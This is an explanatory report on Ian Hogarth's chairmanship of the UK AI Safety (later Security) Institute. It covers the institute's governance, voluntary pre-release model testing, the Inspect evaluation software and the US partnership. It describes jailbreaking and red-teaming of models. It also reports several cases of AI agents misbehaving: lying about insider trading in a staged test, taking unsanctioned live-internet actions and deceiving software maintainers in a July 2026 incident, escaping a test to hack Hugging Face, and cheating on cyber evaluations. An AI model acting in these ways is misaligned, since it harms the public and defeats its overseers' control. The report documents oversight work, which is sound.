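# Ian Hogarth as chair of the UK AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute

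## How the Taskforce became an institute, and what its chair does

Ian Hogarth is a British technology investor and the founding chair of the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their protections. The institute opened in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a smaller team that Hogarth had chaired since June 2023. It works mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of that work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its protections hold.

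Ministers created the institute, funded it and decided where in government it sits. Its researchers and civil servants build and run the tests. Hogarth's part is harder to identify, because official and press accounts often credit everything to "the institute" or to whoever is speaking for it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes him as a co-founder of the institute and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, as the man who created it.

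Before becoming chair, Hogarth founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital firm Plural, where he is still a partner, and invested in more than 50 AI companies. He had also co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field's progress, since 2018. Sunak's government announced his appointment on 18 June 2023 in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The Taskforce kept that name until September. A foundation model is a general-purpose system trained on massive amounts of data, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The Taskforce had £100 million in initial funding. Ministers modelled it on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, so its chair reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and had delegated authority to make decisions quickly.

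### The conversion of November 2023

Sunak announced the new institute on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November, the last day of the summit, Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the details in a letter to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords committee on communications and digital matters. Donelan's ministry (DSIT) also published a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Taskforce became the institute the same day. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) attributed the decision to the ministers, writing that Sunak and Donelan "took the call to double down on the bet they had made" with the Taskforce.

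The letter and the paper share most of their wording, including the mission to "minimise surprise" for Britain and humanity when AI advances quickly and unexpectedly. This mission concerns knowledge, so an institute could fulfil it without having any means of stopping a dangerous model. DSIT gave several reasons why the knowledge had to come from government. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the companies' internal tests. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive information that only governments hold. Donelan (2023) added in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that such tests could have legal ramifications for private actors who ran them, a point the published paper leaves out.

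DSIT gave the institute three functions.

- Evaluations. The early ones were to cover four areas: capabilities that could help criminals or hostile actors, for example in cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; the strength of a system's safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop harmful use; and loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.
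- Foundational research. DSIT accepted that tests alone might never be enough to assess the risks. It therefore wanted work on better methods of evaluation, on tools for governance (ways of checking a system's training data for bias, say), and on approaches to safer AI that companies were neglecting.
- Information exchange. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell one another, and they had no clear channel for telling the government. The institute could act as a trusted intermediary between them, on a voluntary basis.

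When the Taskforce became an institute, two parts of its original job stayed in DSIT as policy work: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Markson (2023) opened *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* with this split. The change left Hogarth with a narrower brief than the one he had accepted in June. The institute still had to examine AI but no longer had to promote it, though DSIT did expect safer AI to lead to wider adoption.

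DSIT also wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for a company's decision to release one. This followed from the government's wider policy of leaving AI to existing regulators and holding off new legislation until it understood the technology better, an understanding the institute was meant to supply. This arrangement did not change when a new party took office in 2024. When a peer asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government on 28 October 2025 that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

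In law, the institute has been a directorate of a ministry, with no statute of its own and no power to make anyone hand over a model. It relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which several first promised at Bletchley Park. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers still received no information about how the leading models are trained and created, and that many people feared its work was insufficient.

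### The chair and the directors

In the 2023 paper, DSIT said Hogarth would continue as chair but did not spell out the chair's duties. The Taskforce's external advisory board would now advise the institute, and a search for a chief executive would begin shortly. Elsewhere, DSIT classed Hogarth as a direct ministerial appointee, which it defined as someone a minister appoints to an office with no basis in statute, usually for a short advisory job such as leading a review (DSIT, 2024).

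His first year was more hands-on than the definition implies. In July 2023 he was recruiting for the Taskforce with Nitarshan Rajkumar, Donelan's adviser on AI policy. In February 2024 he announced that Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford had been hired as research directors, and explained the departure of two earlier recruits. He also reported on what he called the core performance measure, the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 in November to 168 in January. He was building an organisation, and the researchers he had helped to hire did the testing.

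The director heads the staff. The post appears to have begun as the chief executive's job that DSIT advertised in 2023. Oliver Ilott, the first director, had run the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office. He left in August 2025 to become interim director general for AI at DSIT, a position that included responsibility for the institute, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the choice as a sign that the focus on national security was hardening. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute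 adds new executives to top team* reported that Nate Burnikell, a career official, joined as chief strategy officer at the same time.

Jade Leung was named vice-chair a month later. She had come from OpenAI in October 2023, became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024, and from August 2025 also advised the Prime Minister on AI. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons and become vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She would "continue to provide strategic advice" while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford. If the vice-chair's role is advisory, the chair's role is probably advisory by now too.

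The signatures on the institute's public statements also suggest this change. Hogarth wrote the progress reports of February and May 2024 in the first person. The director and the chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote *Our First Year* for the first anniversary that November. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, asked the institute to publish its warning to him about the growing risks of AI. That warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, came from de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The government does not seem to have published any division of duties between chair and director, so the change has to be inferred from evidence like this.

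Burnham had by then moved the institute closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 he broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. Responsibility for the institute went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet within the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The same office houses a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. Unlike Hogarth's similarly named body, it is responsible for the government's AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. That is close to the work DSIT kept for itself in 2023. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott now leads the new taskforce's officials.

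The move brought the institute more influence but no new powers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Burnham cited conversations with the institute when he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also tasked it with publishing proposals for international standards. He asked the companies, but did not require them, to be transparent and responsible and to work with the institute on those standards. He offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

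### Staff and money

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, Rajkumar was the only AI researcher working for DSIT. By 5 February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, and Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In May, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he put the number at over 30.

No headcount for December 2024 has been found, so it is unclear whether the institute met the target. Between February and May it added roughly two researchers a month. At that pace it would have ended the year in the mid-forties, so hiring had to speed up to reach the target. It had certainly passed 60 by June 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. A month earlier, The New York Times had put the total at roughly 100 employees, perhaps by rounding the number of technical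 staff alone. The maximum salary below senior leadership is £145,000 a year, and many of the researchers turned down far higher pay from AI companies.

In 2023 DSIT promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. By June 2026 the institute had a budget of £66 million per financial year and priority access to the government's AI computing programme. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million and compared this with the roughly $10 million that the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive in 2026. Burnham's government has since set aside another £500 million for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but has not said how much of this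 will go to the institute.

### What he sold and what he kept

Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI companies, so he had an obvious conflict of interest in chairing a body that would test some of them. When he was appointed, he agreed terms with DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official. DSIT published them in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), a register that first appeared on 18 October 2024, sixteen months into his chairmanship.

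Under these terms he could not hold investments directly related to the work of the Taskforce or the institute. The government had explained in June 2023 that this covered companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. Four of his holdings were in scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT did not regard it as in scope.

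Hogarth sold the shares at their price in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale, so that he would not gain from events after his appointment. Otherwise, each month's delay in a rising market would have earned him money while he was learning things about these companies that other investors did not know.

The exception is Stability AI, which the register does not list among the sales. It refers instead to arrangements under which Hogarth "will receive no personal financial gain from his shareholding". DSIT did not disclose what those arrangements are or who would receive any gain.

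Hogarth gave up a considerable sum. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion, though new share issues would have diluted an early stake. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. He called the choice "expensive" but right. Neither the newspaper nor DSIT gave the size of his stake, so outsiders can't calculate how much he lost.

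The remaining terms bar him from procurement decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest, and from passing non-public information from the institute to his outside interests. He continues his normal work at Plural but takes no part in its decisions to invest in or divest from companies directly within the institute's scope. He also may not hold a direct economic interest in such companies, unless he counts as a passive minority investor in a collective fund.

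This deals well with the simplest danger, that a chair might enrich himself by favouring a company he owns. It does less to stop him from using what he knows. Without disclosing anything confidential, Hogarth can use unpublished test results to judge where AI is heading and which kinds of business will prosper, and then draw on that judgement in Plural's decisions about companies outside the institute's scope. Much also depends on which companies officials count as "directly within scope", and DSIT did not publish its reasoning on individual companies. As published, his duty to recuse himself at the institute covers procurement but does not mention decisions about which models to test or which findings to release. There is no public evidence that he has exploited these gaps in the terms.

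Matt Clifford, who chairs the government research funding agency ARIA, took a senior lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his public post. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked ministers whether they would ever consider a conflict "too significant to be managed through recusal". Clifford's position is much starker than Hogarth's, because he joined Anthropic, whose shares Hogarth sold. But Hogarth's arrangement with Plural also rests on recusal, so an answer would be relevant to both cases.

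### When his term ends

DSIT recorded three consecutive appointments for Hogarth: from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, from 12 December 2024 to 9 February 2025, and from 10 February to 9 December 2025. The end date of the second marks the institute's change of name, and DSIT updated the register that month expressly to reflect his reappointment. Some wikis wrongly state that he left in February 2025, probably because of that end date.

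No notice of a renewal after 9 December 2025 has come to light, but Hogarth evidently stayed. The New York Times described him as chair in May 2026, in an article for which it interviewed him, and a page on the institute's website did so in June. A later version of that page appears to name him as chair and Leung as vice-chair, which would date it after her appointment on 23 September 2026. The Cabinet Office did not mention the chair when it announced her appointment, and no announcement of a successor to Hogarth has surfaced. He is therefore most probably still chair in December 2026, on terms that the government has not made public. One possible explanation for the missing notice is that DSIT, which kept the register, has been abolished, although it had more than seven months before its abolition to record a renewal.

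## Testing models before release by voluntary agreement

The institute relies on voluntary cooperation that began with a promise AI companies made at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. The UK government's record of the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten company names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth counted nine, presumably because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one company. Ten countries and the European Union also took part. China had joined the broader Bletchley Declaration the day before, but neither China nor any Chinese developer was in this smaller group.

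### What the companies promised

The document is an unsigned chair's statement in which the British hosts recorded what the participants had acknowledged. The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test them, especially for threats to national security and public safety. Developers remained responsible for testing their own models and fixing weaknesses. Governments would share results with one another where they could do so safely.

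The statement sets no deadline for handing over a model, so a company could comply by doing so six months before release or the night before. It also does not specify what access testers get. A company could let them use the finished product, as a customer does, or give them a version with the protections switched off, which shows much more of what the model can do. The participants did not settle who could publish the results, and no company agreed to delay or change a model that did badly.

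The governments roughly settled which of them should test which models. Each accepted a role in testing models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten names on the list belong to American companies, so under this wording most of the responsibility fell to the US government. Britain's claim to test an American model rested on the general promise to collaborate and on a reservation that governments may still protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory.

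Hogarth described the promise more firmly than the text supports. In February 2024 he wrote that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", but in the statement the companies had merely recognised the importance of collaborating on such tests. By May he wrote only that they had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The UK government had told the press in November 2023 that the companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging the safety of these models.

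### How a test runs

The institute explained its methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). Testers usually start with automated question sets, which are quick to run and test broadly but not deeply. Before the Bletchley summit, for example, the institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. A result like this can't show that a model is dangerous, but testers can use it to decide what to examine more closely.

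The next step is red-teaming, in which experts probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. The institute did some of its early red-teaming with Faculty, the British company whose shares Hogarth sold. Basic prompting got past one model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and needed fairly little skill.

Neither method shows whether a model makes a criminal more capable than a search engine would. The institute planned to measure this with human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model and with existing tools. Early evidence showed that in many cases web search and language models gave users about the same information. The models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, which a search engine can't do, but they were wrong so often that they might set a novice back. One early project, a study of cyberattacks with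 the security firm Trail of Bits, relied on experts' judgement and had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it was weak evidence of uplift, as the institute acknowledged.

Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. They need a different kind of test because the risk lies in their actions. At Bletchley the institute showed an experiment by Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, in which a language model managed a fictional company's share portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it to perform and then gave it an inside tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time, and often lied about this when its manager asked. The institute warned that a single staged example cannot show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

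The institute applied these methods to the four areas that DSIT had named in 2023, which it now called misuse, autonomous systems, safeguards and societal impacts. In one early experiment on societal impacts, researchers asked a model for careers advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that the teenager's parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told that they were less affluent.

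The institute could not test every model, so it chose which to test by estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used in training and partly on how widely available the model would be. It kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from gaming the tests, and aimed to publish only "a select portion" of the results. Outsiders therefore can't repeat a test to check its result. A company also can't properly present a test as a clearance, because the institute does not certify models.

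### Access in the first year

Hogarth announced on 5 February 2024 that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing on models from leading companies, but he did not name them. Within days the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted clearer terms. They asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). The Bletchley agreement had not settled either point. The government replied that it would share findings "as appropriate" and expected developers to act on any risks before launch, as quoted in MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. It did not say what it would do if developers launched a model without addressing those risks.

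On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had seen the models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made changes when requested (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024)). Politico then reported that some developers had given no access. In a report that May, Clark's committee expressed concern about this, according to Computer Weekly, and called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access (LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*).

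Hogarth gave a more positive account the same month, writing in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report that the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment and that there had been "real engagement from the leading companies". He did not address the reports of refusals. His account is compatible with Politico's, since he claimed only one completed pre-release test, six months after at least nine companies had made the promise. The committee's concern seems justified on Hogarth's own figures.

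The institute's first detailed published results came from five publicly available language models, which its staff tested in April 2024 and which needed no special access. The staff gave the models colour names and did not identify the developers, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out. Readers could therefore learn what the technology could do in general but not which company's model had done badly.

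For chemistry and biology, AISI (2024) used more than 600 private questions written by experts. For cybersecurity, it set capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve hidden data. The models solved simple challenges aimed at high school students but struggled with university-level ones. They did about as well on the institute's private challenges as on public ones, so they had probably not just memorised the solutions in training.

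The models did worse on tests of their safeguards. The testers put harmful requests to four of the models, some from a public benchmark and some of their own, and had both an automated grader and human experts judge the answers. All four complied under relatively simple jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to override its safeguards, but were less likely to comply when asked directly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

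Access evidently widened after that. Officials said in November 2024 that the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024). That total presumably includes the five public models from April, so fewer were tested before release. By December 2025 the total had passed 30 (MLex, 2025). The testers could still jailbreak every model, but it took them 40 times longer than two years earlier. AISI also found that the models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later.

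### The written agreements

Ministers began signing written agreements with individual companies in 2025. All are memorandums of understanding, which state an intention to cooperate but are not legally binding, and Hogarth signed none of them. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first on 13 February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals mostly with AI in public services, science and the economy. Its only provision on testing is that Anthropic and the institute will continue to collaborate on research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.

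OpenAI's agreement followed in July. According to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation on security "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Neither this agreement nor Anthropic's includes a promise to hand over a model before release or a date for doing so.

Google DeepMind went further in December. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months and provides for the institute to receive "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The parties did not define the phrase. It could mean earlier access than other outside testers get, or fuller access. Google DeepMind could arguably give access only after a model's release and still keep to the agreement.

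A separate agreement between Google DeepMind and the institute covers joint research, including ways to monitor the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in the company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023, which would mean the agreement formalised an existing practice.

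These three agreements also made the government a partner of the companies whose models it tests. Each combines security with plans to use the company's products in public services or to attract its investment. The government and Google DeepMind stated in their agreement that taking part would neither help nor hurt the company in future procurement. There is no such assurance about the tests, and a minister who wants a company's help with public services has some reason to avoid a quarrel over its safeguards.

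### The Mythos test

The institute's best-known test under voluntary access was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

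AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

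Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the gap in average steps is the more useful comparison. The simulated network was also easier than many real ones, because no defenders were watching it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network, but that the test did not establish how it would perform against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

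Soon afterwards, in May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on the corporate attack could be chance, but finishing the industrial attack, which no model had done before, is better evidence of progress. The results also show that one test before release is not enough to track a model's abilities, since the developer can go on improving it.

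Mythos is the strongest case for the institute's way of working. Anthropic, a private company, gave a foreign government's researchers a model it considered too dangerous to sell, and the public had an independent assessment within a week. The institute did not say when it received the model, so it is unclear how early it had access. Anthropic could also have refused access.

### The incident of July 2026

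Close access also brings risks. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that staff had run one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The investigators counted 19 such actions, most of them connected. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the people who ran it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

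Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. This implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for the OpenAI model. These rates apply only to an unusual set-up. To see the most the models could do, the institute had left the internet open and, as a trusted testing partner, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had also misconfigured some tasks, so that the agent wrongly concluded that it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute could not be sure when the agents had understood that their targets were real.

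The institute admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify such access for each test and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Its staff began auditing past tests for similar behaviour they might have missed, and the institute planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

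The institute deserves credit for disclosing all this when no law required it to. The incident still weakens the argument that dangerous models are safer with a government tester, because for a few days in July the test itself put members of the public at risk.

### Whether voluntary access is enough

The main objection to the arrangement is that the companies control it. They decide whether the institute sees a model, and they do not tell its researchers how they trained it. Without that information, the researchers can measure what a model does but find it harder to tell why, or whether its training included tests like theirs. The institute also shares much of its work only with certain companies and government agencies, so the public often can't tell whether a company fixed the faults the institute found.

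The institute answers that companies cooperate more fully with a body they trust. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems the team reports and then report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." His team had recently broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* says that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported giving the institute and its American counterpart access to strengthen their safeguards. Even a law that required companies to deliver models by a certain date could not easily make their engineers helpful.

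This is a good argument for keeping the companies' goodwill, but a weaker one against having legal powers as well. Officials seem to have thought so too. Hersey reported that in November 2024 they expected promised legislation to make it easier to work with more companies. Two years later, Parliament has still not passed it.

Voluntary access also depended on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which drew on reports in Politico and The Telegraph. No dispute with a company had caused the interruption. The White House request was broadly in line with the Bletchley statement, in which each government took responsibility for models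 developed in its own country. A British statute might not have helped much, because American companies would have had to choose between a foreign law and their own government.

In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 September Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair of the science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after this or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. This was the letter in which she also raised Clifford's conflict of interest. She asked for an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. No published reply has surfaced.

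Narayan had faced a similar question in the Commons on 20 May. He first pointed to existing rules on AI at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). Both concern products already in use, so they do not help an institute see a model before its release.

On 12 October, the government announced a package of AI security measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that they included changes to legislation. The government also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that month. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This would be a clear departure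 from the voluntary model, though the power to test would belong to the government and not necessarily to the institute.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work as invaluable but listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In February 2024, the companies had asked the government what would happen in that case.

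## The Inspect software and the partnership with the United States

In spring 2024 the institute tried to make evaluation results easier to compare between institutions. Two testers can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because they differ in how they word the prompts, how many attempts they allow or how strictly they mark the answers. The institute released Inspect, its in-house software for running evaluations, for free, and Hogarth made the case for doing so. It also began working with its new American counterpart under an agreement between the two governments, signed by ministers.

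### How Inspect works

Inspect is open source, so anyone can use, read and alter the code. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the home page of the software's documentation, divides an evaluation into three parts.

- The dataset is a table of samples. Each sample has an input, which is the prompt, and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance on how to grade one.
- The solver gets an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the prompt and collects the reply. A tester can chain several together, for example to make the model reason step by step and then criticise its own answer.
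- The scorer marks the reply against the target, by matching text, by checking the letter of a multiple-choice answer or by asking a model to judge.

In one of the institute's sample questions, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model being tested has to predict where she will look for it. The target answer is "pantry". The model may well answer in a full sentence, so the scorer uses a model to check whether the sentence matches the target.

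Every run also produces a log of the prompts, replies, scores and settings. The log is most useful for comparing results, because a second tester can use it to check whether a model really failed or the scorer marked a correct answer wrong.

UK AISI's *Tutorial* describes the solver for an agent as a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, receives the result and tries again. Its example is a capture-the-flag challenge in which the model can run shell commands and Python code, has three attempts to submit the hidden flag and must stop after 30 messages. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them away from the tester's own computer. The tester decides how isolated the sandbox is, and in the incident of July 2026 the institute had left internet access open.

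### What a score can show

Inspect can report a standard error with each accuracy score. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary across different sets of questions of the same kind. For example, if the scorer marks 62 of a model's 100 answers correct, the accuracy is 0.62 and the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 0.049. Two standard errors either side of the score give a range of about 0.52 to 0.72.

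Suppose a second model scores 0.66 on a separate set of 100 questions. Its standard error is about 0.047, and the standard error of the difference between the models is √(0.049² + 0.047²), or about 0.068. The gap of 0.04 is well below one standard error. More than half the time, two equally good models would differ by at least that much, so the result does not show that the second model is better. A tester would need more than 1,100 questions for each model for a gap this small to exceed the usual threshold of two standard errors. Giving both models the same questions also helps, because the tester can then compare them question by question, and neither gets a harder set.

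### Who uses it

Hogarth explained the release in the institute's May 2024 progress report. He saw a need for coordination across borders and institutions, with roles for academia, start-ups, large companies, government and civil society. "Open source can be a mechanism to coordinate more broadly," he wrote.

The US AI Safety Institute adapted two public benchmarks to run on Inspect for its tests in late 2024. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, were using the software by November 2026. They did not name the users or say how many there were.

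Non-profits have taken over some of the work. In November 2024 the institute opened Inspect Evals, a library that began with dozens of ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library. Its *Inspect Evals* describes contributions from the institute, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a faulty test to upload logs showing the fault, which is only possible because everyone's logs have the same format.

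The evidence is weaker for AI companies. Inspect can run models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, as well as coding agents such as Claude Code, but testers can do this without the companies' involvement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Inspect "could become" the standard for laboratories and commercial testing firms, so they evidently don't think it is the standard yet. Hogarth's hope has come true more clearly among public and non-profit testers than among the companies whose models they test.

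### What shared software leaves unsolved

Inspect runs flawed questions in the same way as sound ones. If a target answer is wrong, or a model memorised the answers in training, every institution that uses the dataset will get the same misleading score.

An evaluation's settings also affect its results. In the standard scorer that uses a model as judge, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester picks another grader, so two teams with identical questions can get different results. In a summer 2026 post listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changed both its measured ability and how fast the whole field appeared to advance. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic scorer that only looks for the flag can give full marks to an agent that cheated, so someone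 has to read the log to detect it.

The institute keeps some of its test questions private, so another government can install Inspect in a few minutes and still be unable to reproduce a British result.

### The memorandum of April 2024

An agreement between governments can help where published code can't, since two institutes that trust each other can exchange private tests and unpublished results. Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists the same undertakings for both sides. The two institutes intended to:

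- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across their activities, subject to national laws and to contracts.

They also planned to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing. "Intend" is the usual verb in a non-binding document, and the governments' publicity went further. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK AI Safety Institutes to work seamlessly with each other* advertised "expert personnel exchanges", which the institutes had only agreed to explore. The institute's own announcement included sharing access to models, but the summary mentions only information. The exception for contracts matters because a company that gives one government access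 to a model can forbid it to share anything with another.

In *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches. Hogarth wrote that the memorandum had "soldered together" the two bodies. On 20 May he also announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco, to work "hand in glove with the US" and to recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. He gave no opening date or number of staff. San Francisco is far from the American institute's base near Washington but close to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the office was probably at least as useful for hiring and contact with companies as for the partnership.

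Some sharing began within weeks. By the time Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the British institute had tested a near-final model and passed its results to the Americans.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each company their findings before release and published them four weeks after Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1 did.

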